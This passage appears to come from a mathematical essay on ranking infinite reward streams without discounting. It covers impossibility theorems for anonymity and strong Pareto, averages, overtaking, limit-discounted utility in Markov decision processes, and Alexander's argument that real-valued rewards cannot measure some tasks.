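- If x(s) also has a reward at step m, then x(s) is at least as good as z(r) at every step and better at infinitely many. By strong Pareto, u(x(s)) is greater than u(z(r)).
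- If x(s) has a 0 at step m, choose a step p whose fraction is at least r and below s. There z(r) has a 0 and x(s) has a 1. Swap steps m and p in z(r). By anonymity, u stays the same. The extra reward is now at a step where x(s) has one too, and x(s) still has infinitely many others, so again u(x(s)) is greater than u(z(r)).

The table shows the second case, with r = 0.3 and s = 0.45.

| Stream | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
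|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| z(0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| z(0.3) with steps 1 and 2 swapped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Before the swap, z(0.3) and x(0.45) are each better than the other at some step. After the swap, x(0.45) is at least as good as z(0.3) at every step, and better at step 7 and at infinitely many later steps.

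In both cases the four utilities are in the order

u(x(r)) < u(z(r)) < u(x(s)) < u(z(s)).

As with the tie-breaking agent, there are too many separate gaps for each to contain a different fraction, so u can't exist.

The proof uses only the comparisons that the two conditions force, and does not assume that u represents a complete ranking. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, connect the theorem to Debreu's condition by showing that no countable set of streams contains a stream in between for every strict comparison of this kind. They also note that the conflict arises only when the future is infinite. With a fixed number of steps, the total number of rewards satisfies both conditions.

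### Complete rankings still exist

The theorem rules out a utility function but still allows a ranking. Svensson (1980) proved in *Equity Among Generations* that some complete and transitive rankings treat all generations equally and satisfy strong Pareto.

Svensson's argument starts from the forced comparisons. Stream b is at least as good as stream c if we can rearrange finitely many steps of b so that its reward is at least as high as c's at every step. This ranking is transitive but incomplete. It doesn't compare 101010... with 010101..., because after any finite rearrangement each stream still has rewards at infinitely many steps where the other has none.

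We can then fill in the missing comparisons using a theorem by Edward Szpilrajn. Suppose b and c are unranked, and we decide to put b above c. Transitivity requires us also to put everything at least as good as b above everything that c is at least as good as. This can't contradict an earlier comparison, since a contradiction would mean that c was already at least as good as b. Szpilrajn showed that we can continue with other unranked pairs until every pair is ranked, without reversing or cancelling any strict preference.

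Such a ranking can have few ties. Greinecker and Nielsen build one in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a correction to Zame's paper of the same name. In their ranking, two streams tie only if a finite rearrangement turns one into the other. There are countably many finite rearrangements, so each stream ties with only countably many others, and two streams of independent coin flips tie with probability 0.

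Zame had asserted the opposite, that almost all pairs must tie. Zame showed that the pairs in which the first stream wins contain no measurable set of positive probability, and neither do the pairs in which the second wins. The mistake was to conclude that the two sets combined contain none either, which doesn't follow when the sets are too irregular to have a probability. Greinecker and Nielsen give a ranking in which the combined set has probability 1. They confirm that Zame's other theorems are correct.

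### Why nobody can write such a ranking down

There are uncountably many unranked pairs, so we can't list them and settle them one at a time, as we could with countably many. Szpilrajn's theorem therefore relies on the *axiom of choice*. Under this axiom, every collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each set, even if nobody can give a rule for picking.

Often we can make the selection by a rule, such as picking the smallest number from each set of whole numbers. But suppose we group together streams that differ at only finitely many steps and want to pick one from each group. We can't always pick the lowest in lexicographic order, because the group containing 1111... also contains 0111..., 00111..., 000111... and so on, each lower than the one before. The axiom of choice guarantees that a selection from all the groups exists, but doesn't specify one. Mathematicians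 call such an existence proof *non-constructive*, because it doesn't provide an example.

Zame shows that no ranking of the kind in Svensson's theorem is measurable, which is the obstacle to a more constructive proof. For binary streams, the argument goes as follows.

Suppose independent fair coin flips generate two streams, b and c, and the event "the agent prefers b to c" has a definite probability. Rearranging finitely many flips in either stream doesn't affect this event, so by the Hewitt–Savage 0–1 law its probability must be 0 or 1. By symmetry, the event "the agent prefers c to b" has the same probability. The two events can't both have probability 1, so both have probability 0. The two streams therefore tie with probability 1, so some fixed stream c* must tie with a coin-flip stream b with probability 1.

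Changing b's first entry to its opposite gives another stream of fair coin flips, which also ties with c* with probability 1. By transitivity, b would then tie with the altered stream. But the two streams differ only at step 1, so by strong Pareto, one ranks above the other. This contradiction means the event can't have a definite probability.

Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. The full axiom of choice fails in this model, but a weaker version, the axiom of dependent choice, holds. Dependent choice allows an infinite sequence of choices in which each may depend on the ones before, and Zame notes that it is enough for almost all of formal economics and classical analysis. Since Solovay's model contains no ranking that satisfies both conditions, dependent choice isn't enough to prove that one exists.

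Zame proves that nobody can define a particular ranking and prove from the standard axioms, including the axiom of choice, that it satisfies both conditions. A computer program can't implement such a ranking either, because any ranking that a program computes from the entries of two streams is measurable, and a ranking that satisfies both conditions is not.

Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Suppose we colour every stream that has infinitely many 1s either red or blue. We thin a stream by changing some of its 1s to 0s while keeping infinitely many 1s. A colouring is *non-Ramsey* if we can thin every stream to a red one and also to a blue one. Simple colourings don't have this property. For example, if we colour a stream red when its first reward comes at an odd step and blue otherwise,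 every thinning of 101010... is red.

Proving that a non-Ramsey colouring exists requires some form of the axiom of choice, and Lauwers shows that any complete ranking that satisfies both conditions would yield such a colouring. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) proves that these rankings require strictly more of the axiom of choice than non-Ramsey or non-measurable sets do.

The tie-breaking agent's ranking has no real-valued utility, but its rule fits in one sentence. The lack of a utility function therefore doesn't explain why complete rankings that satisfy both anonymity and strong Pareto are impossible to describe. An agent that wants both conditions has neither a utility function nor a usable complete rule. It can leave some pairs unranked, as overtaking and other common rules do, or weaken one of the conditions.

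### How much of strong Pareto can a utility keep?

Most research keeps anonymity and weakens strong Pareto, so that utility must rise only when enough steps improve. Each row of the table covers a type of improvement in which no step gets worse, and shows whether some anonymous real-valued function on binary streams always rises with it.

| Steps that improve | Does such a function exist? |
|---|---|
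| At least one (strong Pareto) | No |
| Infinitely many | No |
| A share of the first n steps that comes arbitrarily close to 1 again and again | No |
| A share of the first n steps that eventually stays above some positive number | Yes |
| All but finitely many (*almost weak Pareto*) | Yes |
| Every step (*weak Pareto*) | Yes |

Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero proved the second row's result in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*. An agent therefore can't obtain a real-valued utility by ignoring improvements that affect only finitely many steps.

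The third row comes from *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020). They adapt the proof above by giving each fraction a whole block of steps. Block k ends at step k!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, so it makes up a share 1 − 1/k of all steps so far. Block 5, for example, runs from step 25 to step 120 and contains 96 of the first 120 steps. To form z(r), they raise infinitely many blocks whose fractions decrease towards r. For any s above r, only finitely many of these fractions are at least s, so a finite swap is still enough to compare z(r) with x(s).

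The first positive result uses the average reward over the first n steps, for each n. The utility is the largest number u such that, for any number smaller than u, these averages eventually stay above it. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2021), in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*, credit this use of the lower long-run average to Petri. Swapping finitely many rewards doesn't change the utility. If at least a tenth of the steps improve from 0 to 1 in the long run, the utility rises by at least 0.1.

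The lower average misses improvements that are large but uneven. Suppose rewards come at step 2, at steps 7 to 24, at steps 121 to 720, and so on, with each run starting just after the factorial of an odd number and ending at the factorial of the next number. The average is 86% after 720 steps but only 12% after 5,040. It keeps swinging between highs that approach 1 and lows that approach 0, so the lower average is 0, the same as for endless 0s.

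### Almost weak Pareto and the allowed rewards

Whether a weaker condition allows a utility can also depend on which rewards are possible at a single step. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, give the exact condition for almost weak Pareto. An anonymous real-valued function that satisfies it exists if and only if the set of allowed rewards contains no copy of the integers, meaning no values in the pattern

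... < a₋₂ < a₋₁ < a₀ < a₁ < a₂ < ...

that continue without end in both directions. Equivalently, every non-empty set of allowed rewards must have a lowest or a highest member.

The values 1, 2, 3, ... pass this test, as does any finite set. The interval from 0 to 1 fails, because it contains ..., 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, .... Weak Pareto has the same condition, so requiring the utility to increase even when finitely many steps are unimproved rules out no additional sets. When the set fails the test, complete rankings that satisfy anonymity and almost weak Pareto still exist, but all of them are non-constructive.

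The set containing only 0 and 1 is finite, so it passes. But both weak conditions constrain binary streams very little. A step improves only by going from 0 to 1, so weak Pareto applies to just one pair, endless 1s and endless 0s. Zame notes that we can satisfy it by ranking endless 1s first and tying everything else. Almost weak Pareto is slightly stronger, because it applies whenever one stream eventually has only 1s, the other eventually has only 0s, and the first is no worse at any step. Zame's ranking violates it by tying 0111... with endless 0s.

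Dubey and Laguzzi's simplest construction compares streams by how many steps fall below each level of reward. When the only rewards are 0 and 1, this means counting the zeros. We can give a stream with k zeros the utility 1/(1 + k), and a stream with infinitely many zeros the utility 0. Then 111... gets 1, 0111... gets 1/2, and 00111... gets 1/3, but 000..., 1000... and 101010... all get 0.

The general construction also counts the steps at or above each level, which here means counting the 1s. We can then give a stream with only k rewards the utility −1/(1 + k), so endless 0s get −1 and 1000... gets −1/2. Streams with infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s all still get 0. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 90% on each pull and another with probability 10%, with all pulls independent. Both levers produce infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s with probability 1,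 so an agent with this utility is indifferent between them.

### What every anonymous utility must miss

We can do better by combining the two approaches. A stream with infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s gets its lower long-run average, which is from 0 to 1. A stream with only k 0s gets the value 1 + 1/(1 + k), and a stream with only k 1s gets −1/(1 + k). This utility gives the 90% lever the higher value, and it increases with every extra reward in a stream that has finitely many 0s or finitely many 1s. It still gives 101010... and 111010... the same value, because one extra reward doesn't change a long-run average.

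No other formula can fix this completely. The streams in Basu and Mitra's proof all have infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s, so any anonymous utility must fail on some streams of this kind. Suppose a utility u satisfies anonymity and never falls when a step improves. The finite swap still shows that u(z(r)) is no higher than u(x(s)) whenever r is less than s. The intervals between u(x(r)) and u(z(r)) therefore don't overlap, and only countably many can have positive length. For all other r, x(r) and z(r) have the same utility, even though z(r) is x(r) with one more reward.

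Ranking only computable streams avoids the problem, as it did for the tie-breaking agent, but this again fails when rewards are random. Gorno and Monteiro show that if there are only countably many alternatives, and the forced comparisons contain no cycle with a strict preference, then some utility respects all of those comparisons. The comparisons that follow from anonymity and strong Pareto contain no such cycle.

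## Totals, averages and overtaking

No real-valued utility satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto, but several well-known criteria compare endless streams without discounting. Each of them gives something up. To see what, we can apply them all to the same five streams:

- 111..., with a reward at every step
- 0111..., the same stream delayed by one step
- 1010..., with a reward at every odd step
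- 0101..., the alternating stream delayed by one step
- the *block stream* 1 00 1111 00000000 ..., in which each block is twice as long as the one before

Anonymity and strong Pareto together settle seven of the ten pairs. The stream 111... must come first because it has a reward at every step. The stream 0111... must come second. It has every reward of 0101... and more. By anonymity, it is also as good as 10111..., which swaps its first two steps and has every reward of 1010... and more, and likewise for the block stream. The two conditions don't determine how the last three streams rank against each other.

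### Adding up the rewards

The simplest criterion counts the rewards. A stream with a single reward has a total of 1 whether that reward comes now or in a thousand steps, so the agent is indifferent to its timing. But all five of our streams contain infinitely many rewards, so their totals are all infinite. An agent that compares totals is therefore indifferent between 111... and 0101..., which violates strong Pareto.

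The total ranks every pair of streams. A real-valued utility can represent this ranking, even though infinity is not a real number. A stream with k rewards gets utility k/(k + 1), and a stream with infinitely many rewards gets utility 1. The problem is that the total ties all streams with infinitely many rewards. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, compares the total to a camera sensor that records a bright scene as pure white. If a step can bring a reward of 2, the total even ties 222... with 111... . Ord proposes taking totals in the hyperreal numbers, which include many different infinite quantities.

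### The long-run average

The long-run average is the limit, as n grows, of the total over the first n steps divided by n. It is 1 for both 111... and 0111..., and 1/2 for both 1010... and 0101.... Ord compares it to a dark filter over a lens, because it reveals the large difference between 111... and 222... but hides the single reward that separates 111... from 0111....

Any other finite loss also leaves the average unchanged. A stream with no rewards for a million steps and a reward at every step afterwards still has an average of 1. A single reward adds nothing to the average, so the agent is indifferent between getting it now, getting it later and never getting it.

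The block stream's average has no limit. It is 5/7 after 7 steps, 5/15 after 15, 21/31 after 31 and 21/63 after 63, and it keeps swinging between highs that approach 2/3 and lows of 1/3. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) uses this stream as an example of rewards with no long-run average. We can still give every stream a number by using the lower limit of its average, which is 1/3 for the block stream and ranks it below the alternating streams, or the upper limit, which is 2/3 and ranks it above them.

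Other possibilities lie between these two. Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, starts from conditions under which a stream's value equals its average whenever that average exists, and asks what they imply for streams that have no average. One condition is that if one stream's running total is at least as high as another's from some step on, the first stream can't get a lower value. This condition keeps the block stream's value between 1/3 and 2/3 but doesn't determine it exactly.

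Nakamura shows that we can also use discounted sums. Multiply the discounted sum by 1 − γ, so that the weights add up to 1, and let γ approach 1. When a stream has a long-run average, the result converges to it. For the block stream, the result is

(γ − γ² + γ⁴ − γ⁸ + ...)/γ.

Keating and Reade (2000), in *Summability of Alternating Gap Series*, show that the series in brackets does not converge as γ approaches 1. It oscillates around 1/2 by only about 0.00275 in each direction, so its lower and upper limits are about 0.497 and 0.503, compared with 1/3 and 2/3 for the running average. The oscillations are so small because discounting reduces the weight of later steps gradually, while the running average cuts them off at step n. The block stream still ranks below 1010... by the lower limit and above it by the upper limit.

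Lower averages also don't always add up correctly. Swapping the 0s and 1s of the block stream gives 0 11 0000 11111111 ..., whose lower average is also 1/3. An agent that receives both streams at once gets a reward of 1 at every step, so its average is 1, but the two lower averages add up to only 2/3. Nakamura proves that some extensions of the average do add up correctly for all streams. The proof relies on the axiom of choice, so it doesn't construct one, and whether the axiom is necessary here is an open question.

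### Li and Wakker's axioms

What would an agent have to accept in order to rank streams by their average? Li and Wakker (2024), in *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams*, give an exact answer for any collection of streams that includes all the *periodic* ones, those that repeat a finite block forever. Every stream in the collection has a long-run average utility, and the agent ranks them all by it, exactly when seven conditions hold:

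1. Order: the ranking is complete and transitive.
2. Archimedean condition: suppose repeating block x is better than repeating block y, where x and y have the same length. Then enough copies of x in place of y make up for any fixed disadvantage elsewhere in a longer repeated block.
3. Fairness: rearranging the entries inside a repeated block makes no difference.
4. Independence: if two repeated blocks of the same length have the same first entry, replacing that entry in both doesn't change which stream is better.
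5. Boundedness: the running averages of a stream don't grow or fall without limit.
6. Stability: take any two periodic streams, one better than the other. If we repeat the first n entries of a stream forever, then from some n on the result is always at most as good as the better one, or always at least as good as the worse one.
7. Denseness: one stream is better than another exactly when we can fit two periodic streams, one better than the other, between them. From some n on, repeating the first n entries of the better stream must beat both, and repeating the first n entries of the worse stream must lose to both.

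The first four conditions are enough to rank periodic streams. For example, 10 and 1100 give equally good streams when repeated, because 1010 is a rearrangement of 1100. To compare 10 with 110, we write both as blocks of six, 101010 and 110110, which contain three and four 1s. The other three conditions extend the ranking to streams that never repeat. Boundedness holds automatically when every reward is 0 or 1.

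The theorem doesn't rank the block stream, because the stability condition excludes it. Repeating 11100 gives an average of 3/5, and repeating 11000 gives 2/5. The block stream's running average rises above 3/5 and falls below 2/5 infinitely often, which violates the condition.

Denseness implies that 111... and 0111... are tied. The running average of 0111... is (n − 1)/n, which eventually exceeds the average of any periodic stream that contains a 0. No periodic stream therefore lies between the two, so neither can be better. Between periodic streams, however, the average satisfies strong Pareto, because an extra reward in the repeated block recurs forever.

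Most of the dispute about averages concerns fairness. Fairness resembles anonymity, but it covers rearrangements of a repeated block, which move infinitely many rewards at once. By itself, it makes 1010... and 0101... equally good. Li and Wakker show that none of the seven conditions is redundant. For example, when any real number can be a reward, a discounted sum over periodic streams satisfies every condition except fairness.

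### Overtaking

Overtaking compares two streams by their running totals, without asking what either is worth. There are two versions, which differ in how they treat equal totals:

- Strict overtaking: b is better than c if, from some step on, b's running total is always higher than c's.
- Weak overtaking: b is at least as good as c if, from some step on, b's running total is never lower than c's. It is better if the reverse doesn't also hold.

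Both versions rank 111... above 0111..., since the total for 111... is always one higher. A finite loss therefore affects the ranking, which it doesn't do under the average. Both versions also rank 0111... above the other three streams. For example, its total is higher than that of 1010... from step 4 onwards.

The versions disagree about the alternating streams:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
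|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for 1010... | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total for 0101... | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The difference in totals keeps returning to 0, so 1010... is never permanently ahead, and strict overtaking leaves the pair unranked. Weak overtaking prefers 1010... because it is never behind. In *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) distinguish a further version that allows one total to fall short by an amount that shrinks to 0. When rewards are only 0 or 1, totals are whole numbers, so this version agrees with weak overtaking.

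Some economists object that preferring 1010... to 0101... is a kind of impatience, since each stream has a reward at half of its steps. Jonsson and Voorneveld recount the reply that an agent that treats the two streams as equally good must give up either Koopmans's stationarity condition or strong Pareto. Suppose the streams tie. By stationarity, putting a 0 in front of both preserves the tie, so 0101... ties with 00101.... By transitivity, 1010... then ties with 00101.... But these streams differ only at step 1, where 1010... has an extra reward, so the tie violates strong Pareto.

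The average violates strong Pareto. Nakamura describes a *fixed-step* version of overtaking that violates stationarity instead. It compares running totals only at every kth step, for some k. The streams 1010... and 0101... tie because their totals are equal at every even step. Adding a 0 to the front of each puts the first stream ahead by one at every even step, so it ranks higher.

Under weak overtaking, a single reward is equally good now or later, because the running totals are equal once it has arrived in both streams. Strict overtaking implies only that neither stream is better. Neither version ranks every pair. For example, the block stream's total is higher than that of 1010... after 7 steps (5 against 4), lower after 15 (5 against 8) and higher again after 31 (21 against 16), and the order keeps reversing forever. The two versions also don't assign numbers to streams, and no real-valued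 function could match their comparisons, because these include all the comparisons that strong Pareto and anonymity require.

### Discounted sums as γ approaches 1

*Limit-discounted utility*, which Jonsson and Voorneveld introduce under the name limit-discounted utilitarianism, also compares two streams at a time. We subtract one discounted sum from the other and let γ approach 1. Stream b is at least as good as c if the lower limit of the difference is 0 or more. For the alternating streams the difference is

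1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + ... = 1/(1 + γ).

This difference is 0.526 at γ = 0.9 and 0.5025 at γ = 0.99, and it tends to 1/2, so 1010... is better. The long-run average does not reflect the difference because it corresponds to multiplying by 1 − γ before taking the limit, which shrinks any finite advantage to 0.

A single reward at step 1 is worth 1 − γ³ more than the same reward at step 4. This difference tends to 0 as γ tends to 1, so the agent is indifferent between them. But delaying a whole stream by one step lowers its value, in the limit, by the stream's long-run average, if it has one. The loss is 1 for 111... and 1/2 for 1010.... Jonsson and Voorneveld call this the compensation principle, since inserting a reward equal to the average at the start makes up for the delay.

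We can derive the 1/2 without discounting. Delaying 1010... by two steps gives 001010..., which is the original stream without its first reward, so the two delays together reduce the value by exactly 1. By stationarity, the second delay reduces the value by as much as the first, so each reduces it by 1/2.

Limit-discounted utility satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and stationarity. It also ranks more pairs than overtaking does. For example, overtaking can't rank the streams that repeat 101001 and 010110, because the difference between their running totals repeats 1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 and neither stays ahead. The average of that difference is 1/6, which is also the limit of the difference between the discounted sums, so limit-discounted utility ranks the first stream higher.

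Limit-discounted utility never reverses a preference given by weak overtaking, but it can turn one into a tie. Jonsson and Voorneveld's example is a stream with rewards only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Weak overtaking ranks it above the same stream delayed by one step. Limit-discounted utility ranks the two equally, because the rewards become so rare that the long-run average is 0.

Some pairs remain unranked. The difference between the discounted sums of the block stream and the alternating stream 1010... is a quantity that oscillates between about −0.00275 and 0.00275, divided by 1 − γ. As γ approaches 1, the divisor shrinks, so the swings in the difference grow without limit. Each time 1 − γ halves, the lead switches to the other stream and roughly doubles. For example, the alternating stream is ahead by about 4.0 at γ = 0.9993, and the block stream is ahead by about 7.7 at γ = 0.99965.

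A cleverer formula won't remove all such gaps, because nobody can write down a complete ranking that keeps both strong Pareto and anonymity.

### Choosing policies in Markov decision processes

An agent doesn't need to rank every pair of streams if its choices only lead to streams it can rank. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) applies this idea to Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. A *stationary* policy always picks the same action in the same state, and Jonsson evaluates it by the expected reward at each step.

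One of Jonsson's examples shows how the criteria differ. The agent has only one choice that matters, between an action that yields rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0, ... and one that yields c, 2, 0, 2, .... The running total of the first stream minus that of the second alternates between 2 − c and −c.

- Overtaking finds no best policy when c lies strictly between 0 and 2, because neither stream stays ahead.
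- The long-run average is 1 for both streams whatever c is, so the agent might as well take the first action even if c is a million.
- Limit-discounted utility gives the first action an advantage of 1 − c. The agent takes it when c is below 1, takes the second when c is above 1, and is indifferent when c is exactly 1.

Limit-discounted utility can rank any two streams that come from stationary policies in such a process. With finitely many states, the expected rewards approach a repeating pattern exponentially fast. If two streams have different long-run averages, the one with the higher average is better, because the difference between the discounted sums grows without limit. If the averages are equal, the difference between the running totals also approaches a repeating pattern, and the average of that pattern determines the ranking. A stationary policy can't produce the block stream, because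 it can't keep track of ever longer blocks with finitely many states.

The criterion is older in this field than in ethics. David Blackwell introduced it in 1962 and showed that some stationary policy is always optimal by it. Jonsson argues that the criterion is hard to avoid. Suppose a criterion satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity, stationarity and two further conditions. The first is that adding the same stream to both sides doesn't change a preference. The second is that if one stream is better than another when we cut both off after n steps, for all large enough n, then it is at least as good overall. Then any policy that is best among stationary policies by such a criterion is also best by limit-discounted utility.

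### Objections to the limit

*Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, a forum post about Jonsson's result, argues that streams from Markov decision processes may be the only ones a decision-maker needs to compare, since a person, for example, plausibly has only finitely many possible brain states. The post also raises two doubts. First, the reward for each state has to stay fixed, but we may learn that a state is better or worse than we thought, for example if insects turn out to be more conscious than expected. Second, there is always some probability that the model is wrong, and the theory includes no way to handle that possibility.

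The post expresses the hope that limit-discounted utility, or something similar, can compare any two streams that a program can produce. Limit-discounted utility itself can't, because it can't rank the block stream against 1010..., and short programs can print both. The finite-state argument therefore depends on the assumption that the agent's memory is bounded. An agent that can count without limit could pull one lever for 1 step, another for 2, the first for 4, and so on.

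One commenter objects that discounting makes everything after some horizon negligible. This is true for any fixed γ, but the horizon recedes as γ approaches 1, and endless rewards eventually outweigh any finite number of rewards, however late they start. As noted in another comment, the result also depends on the order of the steps, because rearranging infinitely many of them can turn 101010... into 100100.... This is harmless for moments in time, which have a natural order, but it is a serious problem if the entries stand for infinitely many people with no natural order. Averages and overtaking have the same problem.

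Hutter objects that if an agent first finds the best policy for each γ and then takes the limit of those policies, the limiting policy can perform very badly. We can avoid this in a finite Markov decision process, because a single stationary policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Hutter doubts that the real world meets such conditions. Mistakes such as losing an arm are irreversible, the agent can't observe everything, and the limits may not exist outside a restricted class of processes.

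### The five streams side by side

In the table, ">" means "better than" and "=" means "tied with".

| Criterion | Ranking of the five streams | One reward, now or later | Ranks every pair? | Gives a real number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain total | All tied | Tied | Yes | Only if the rewards are finite in number |
| Average, lower limit | 111... = 0111... > 1010... = 0101... > block stream | Tied, and worth nothing | Yes | Yes |
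| Average, upper limit | 111... = 0111... > block stream > 1010... = 0101... | Tied, and worth nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Strict overtaking | 111... > 0111... > the other three, which are unranked | Neither is better | No | No |
| Weak overtaking | 111... > 0111... > 1010... > 0101...; block stream below the first two, unranked against the others | Tied | No | No |
| Limit-discounted utility | Same as weak overtaking | Tied | No | No |

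## Payoffs infinitely better than others

An agent that counts its rewards without discounting regards 11000... as one reward better than 1000..., and 111000... as one reward better than that. After any finite number of these equal steps, 1111... is still better than the stream we have reached, so for this agent endless 1s are infinitely better than a single 1.

Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that real-valued rewards can't measure payoffs like these accurately. If that is right, an agent that learns only from real-valued rewards will misjudge some tasks, however well it learns.

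### Alexander's argument

1. Real numbers are *Archimedean*. Pick any fixed gap r above 0. If each number in an endless sequence is at least r higher than the one before, the sequence eventually passes every real number.
2. Some tasks have an endless series of outcomes, each significantly better than the last, and one further outcome that is significantly better than all of them.
3. So no real-valued reward accurately measures the outcomes of such a task.
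4. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can take on any intellectual task a person can, should have no trouble attempting these tasks.
5. Traditional reinforcement learning uses real-valued rewards, so it probably won't lead to AGI.

The third step depends on a definition. A function f *accurately measures* a set of outcomes if there is a single number r above 0 such that, for any outcomes x and y, x is significantly worse than y exactly when f(x) is at most f(y) − r.

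To prove this, call the outcomes in the endless series x0, x1, x2, ... and the further outcome y, and suppose some function f measures them accurately. Each step up the series adds at least r, so f(xn) is at least f(x0) + nr, which is more than f(y) when n is large enough. But y is significantly better than xn, so f(y) should be at least r more than f(xn), which is a contradiction. For example, if r is 1, f(x0) is 0 and f(y) is a million, then f(xn) is at least as large as f(y) by the millionth step.

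### Why the gap has to be fixed

Real numbers can put these outcomes in the right order. We can give the series the values 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ... and y the value 1, as the utility k/(k + 1) does for plain totals. The tie-breaking agent's order, by contrast, doesn't fit on the number line at all. The problem here is that the gaps between utilities have to shrink. The thousandth and thousand-and-first rewards each raise the utility by only about a millionth, and a little noise in the signal would hide the difference.

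So the argument is only as strong as the case for a fixed gap. Calling each outcome "significantly" better than the last doesn't by itself mean that the improvements are equal or have a minimum size on any scale. A fixed gap needs an independent justification, and at least two are available.

Economists use *semiorders* to model limits on what an agent can notice. For example, someone may not be able to tell two cups of coffee apart if they differ by a grain of sugar, but can if they differ by a spoonful. The natural numerical model is a utility with a threshold of 1, so that the person prefers y to x exactly when u(y) is more than u(x) + 1. *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders* (Estevan, 2020) gives the known conditions for such a utility, which are a counterpart of Debreu's order-density and a condition called regularity. Regularity rules out an endless series of noticeable improvements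 that all fall noticeably short of some further outcome, and an endless series of noticeable declines that all stay noticeably above one. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) also describes regularity as a well-known necessary condition. Alexander's impossibility result is therefore close to one that economists already had.

The other justification assumes that payoffs can be added and subtracted, and that adding the same payoff to two sides never changes which is better. Pivato (2011), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, recalls Hölder's theorem that such a system fits inside the real numbers, with its sums and order preserved, exactly when it is Archimedean. The utility k/(k + 1) preserves the order but not the sums, since one reward is worth 1/2 and two are worth 2/3 instead of 1. If an agent wants every extra reward to add the same amount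 of utility, no real number is large enough to be the utility of endless 1s.

### Are there such tasks?

The running times of algorithms are a clear mathematical example of this pattern. On an input of length n, an algorithm that takes n² steps is significantly slower than one that takes n steps, and one that takes n³ steps is slower still, but 2ⁿ eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

Alexander describes a task in which an agent types up mathematical theories and receives applause according to their strength. The agent could start with Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so adding an axiom that the previous theory is consistent gives a stronger theory. The agent can repeat this forever. Adding to Peano arithmetic the axiom that all these theories combined are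 consistent gives a theory stronger than any of them. No program can judge the strength of every theory, so in a modified version the agent must also prove, from the standard axioms of set theory, that its theory is consistent.

This task has an endless series with something above it, but the applause need not rise by a fixed amount each time. There are only countably many theories, so some real-valued reward gives every stronger theory a higher number. That reward would be enough for an agent that wanted the strongest theory it could find, as long as it chose between theories it was certain to produce.

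The surgery example is closer to a practical problem. Alexander quotes a survey by Wirth and colleagues that describes reinforcement learning applied to cancer treatment. The designers want to avoid a patient's death above all else, but an infinite penalty breaks the usual algorithms, so they have to choose an arbitrary finite one. Alexander then imagines a robotic surgeon with an endless list of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the one before but all significantly better than killing the patient. This is the same pattern in reverse, and the same proof applies.

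The endless list is hard to believe, however. With only ten bad procedures, penalties of 1 to 10 for the procedures and 11 for death satisfy the definition with r = 1. The trouble in surgery comes from risk, which needs only a few outcomes. If the penalty for death is a million, an agent will accept a one-in-two-million risk of death to gain a single extra reward. For any finite penalty, the agent will accept a small enough risk of death.

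In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) assume that any chance of one unsafe outcome, however slight, makes an option worse than every safe option. Such preferences need a utility with two parts. The agent first compares the probabilities of staying safe, and compares expected rewards only if these are equal. In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and with discounting in both parts, a single deterministic policy is still best from every starting state.

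Goals that can't be traded off against each other may be uncommon in practice. A hospital that put survival first in this sense would refuse to operate on a painful knee, because every anaesthetic carries some risk of death. Most people who say that a death must be avoided "at any cost" don't mean to rule out such operations.

The opposite attitude is easier to sympathise with. In *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, Lehmann describes a patient who will die within weeks without surgery. The operation will bring either a long, happy life or immediate death. A patient who thinks a few more weeks are insignificant compared with a long life may choose surgery given any positive chance of success. Lehmann says we shouldn't dismiss this choice as irrational, but doesn't say everyone should make it.

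So some reasonable preferences can't be measured with real numbers. The conclusion about AGI also depends on the assumption that an agent can't handle a task properly unless its training rewards measure that task accurately. But a student can learn to compare infinite sets from a teacher who gives marks out of 100. Pass-or-fail rewards can likewise train a model to do mathematics without measuring how strong any theory is. The argument is therefore better evidence of limits on what rewards can represent than of limits on what agents can learn from them.

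### The two buttons

Alexander argues that a very large number can't replace an infinite reward, using an environment with two buttons. The red button gives a reward of 1 on every press. The blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and nothing on the others. The wait for the next blue reward keeps doubling but is always finite, and finitely many 1s never add up to an infinite reward, so the agent should keep pressing blue.

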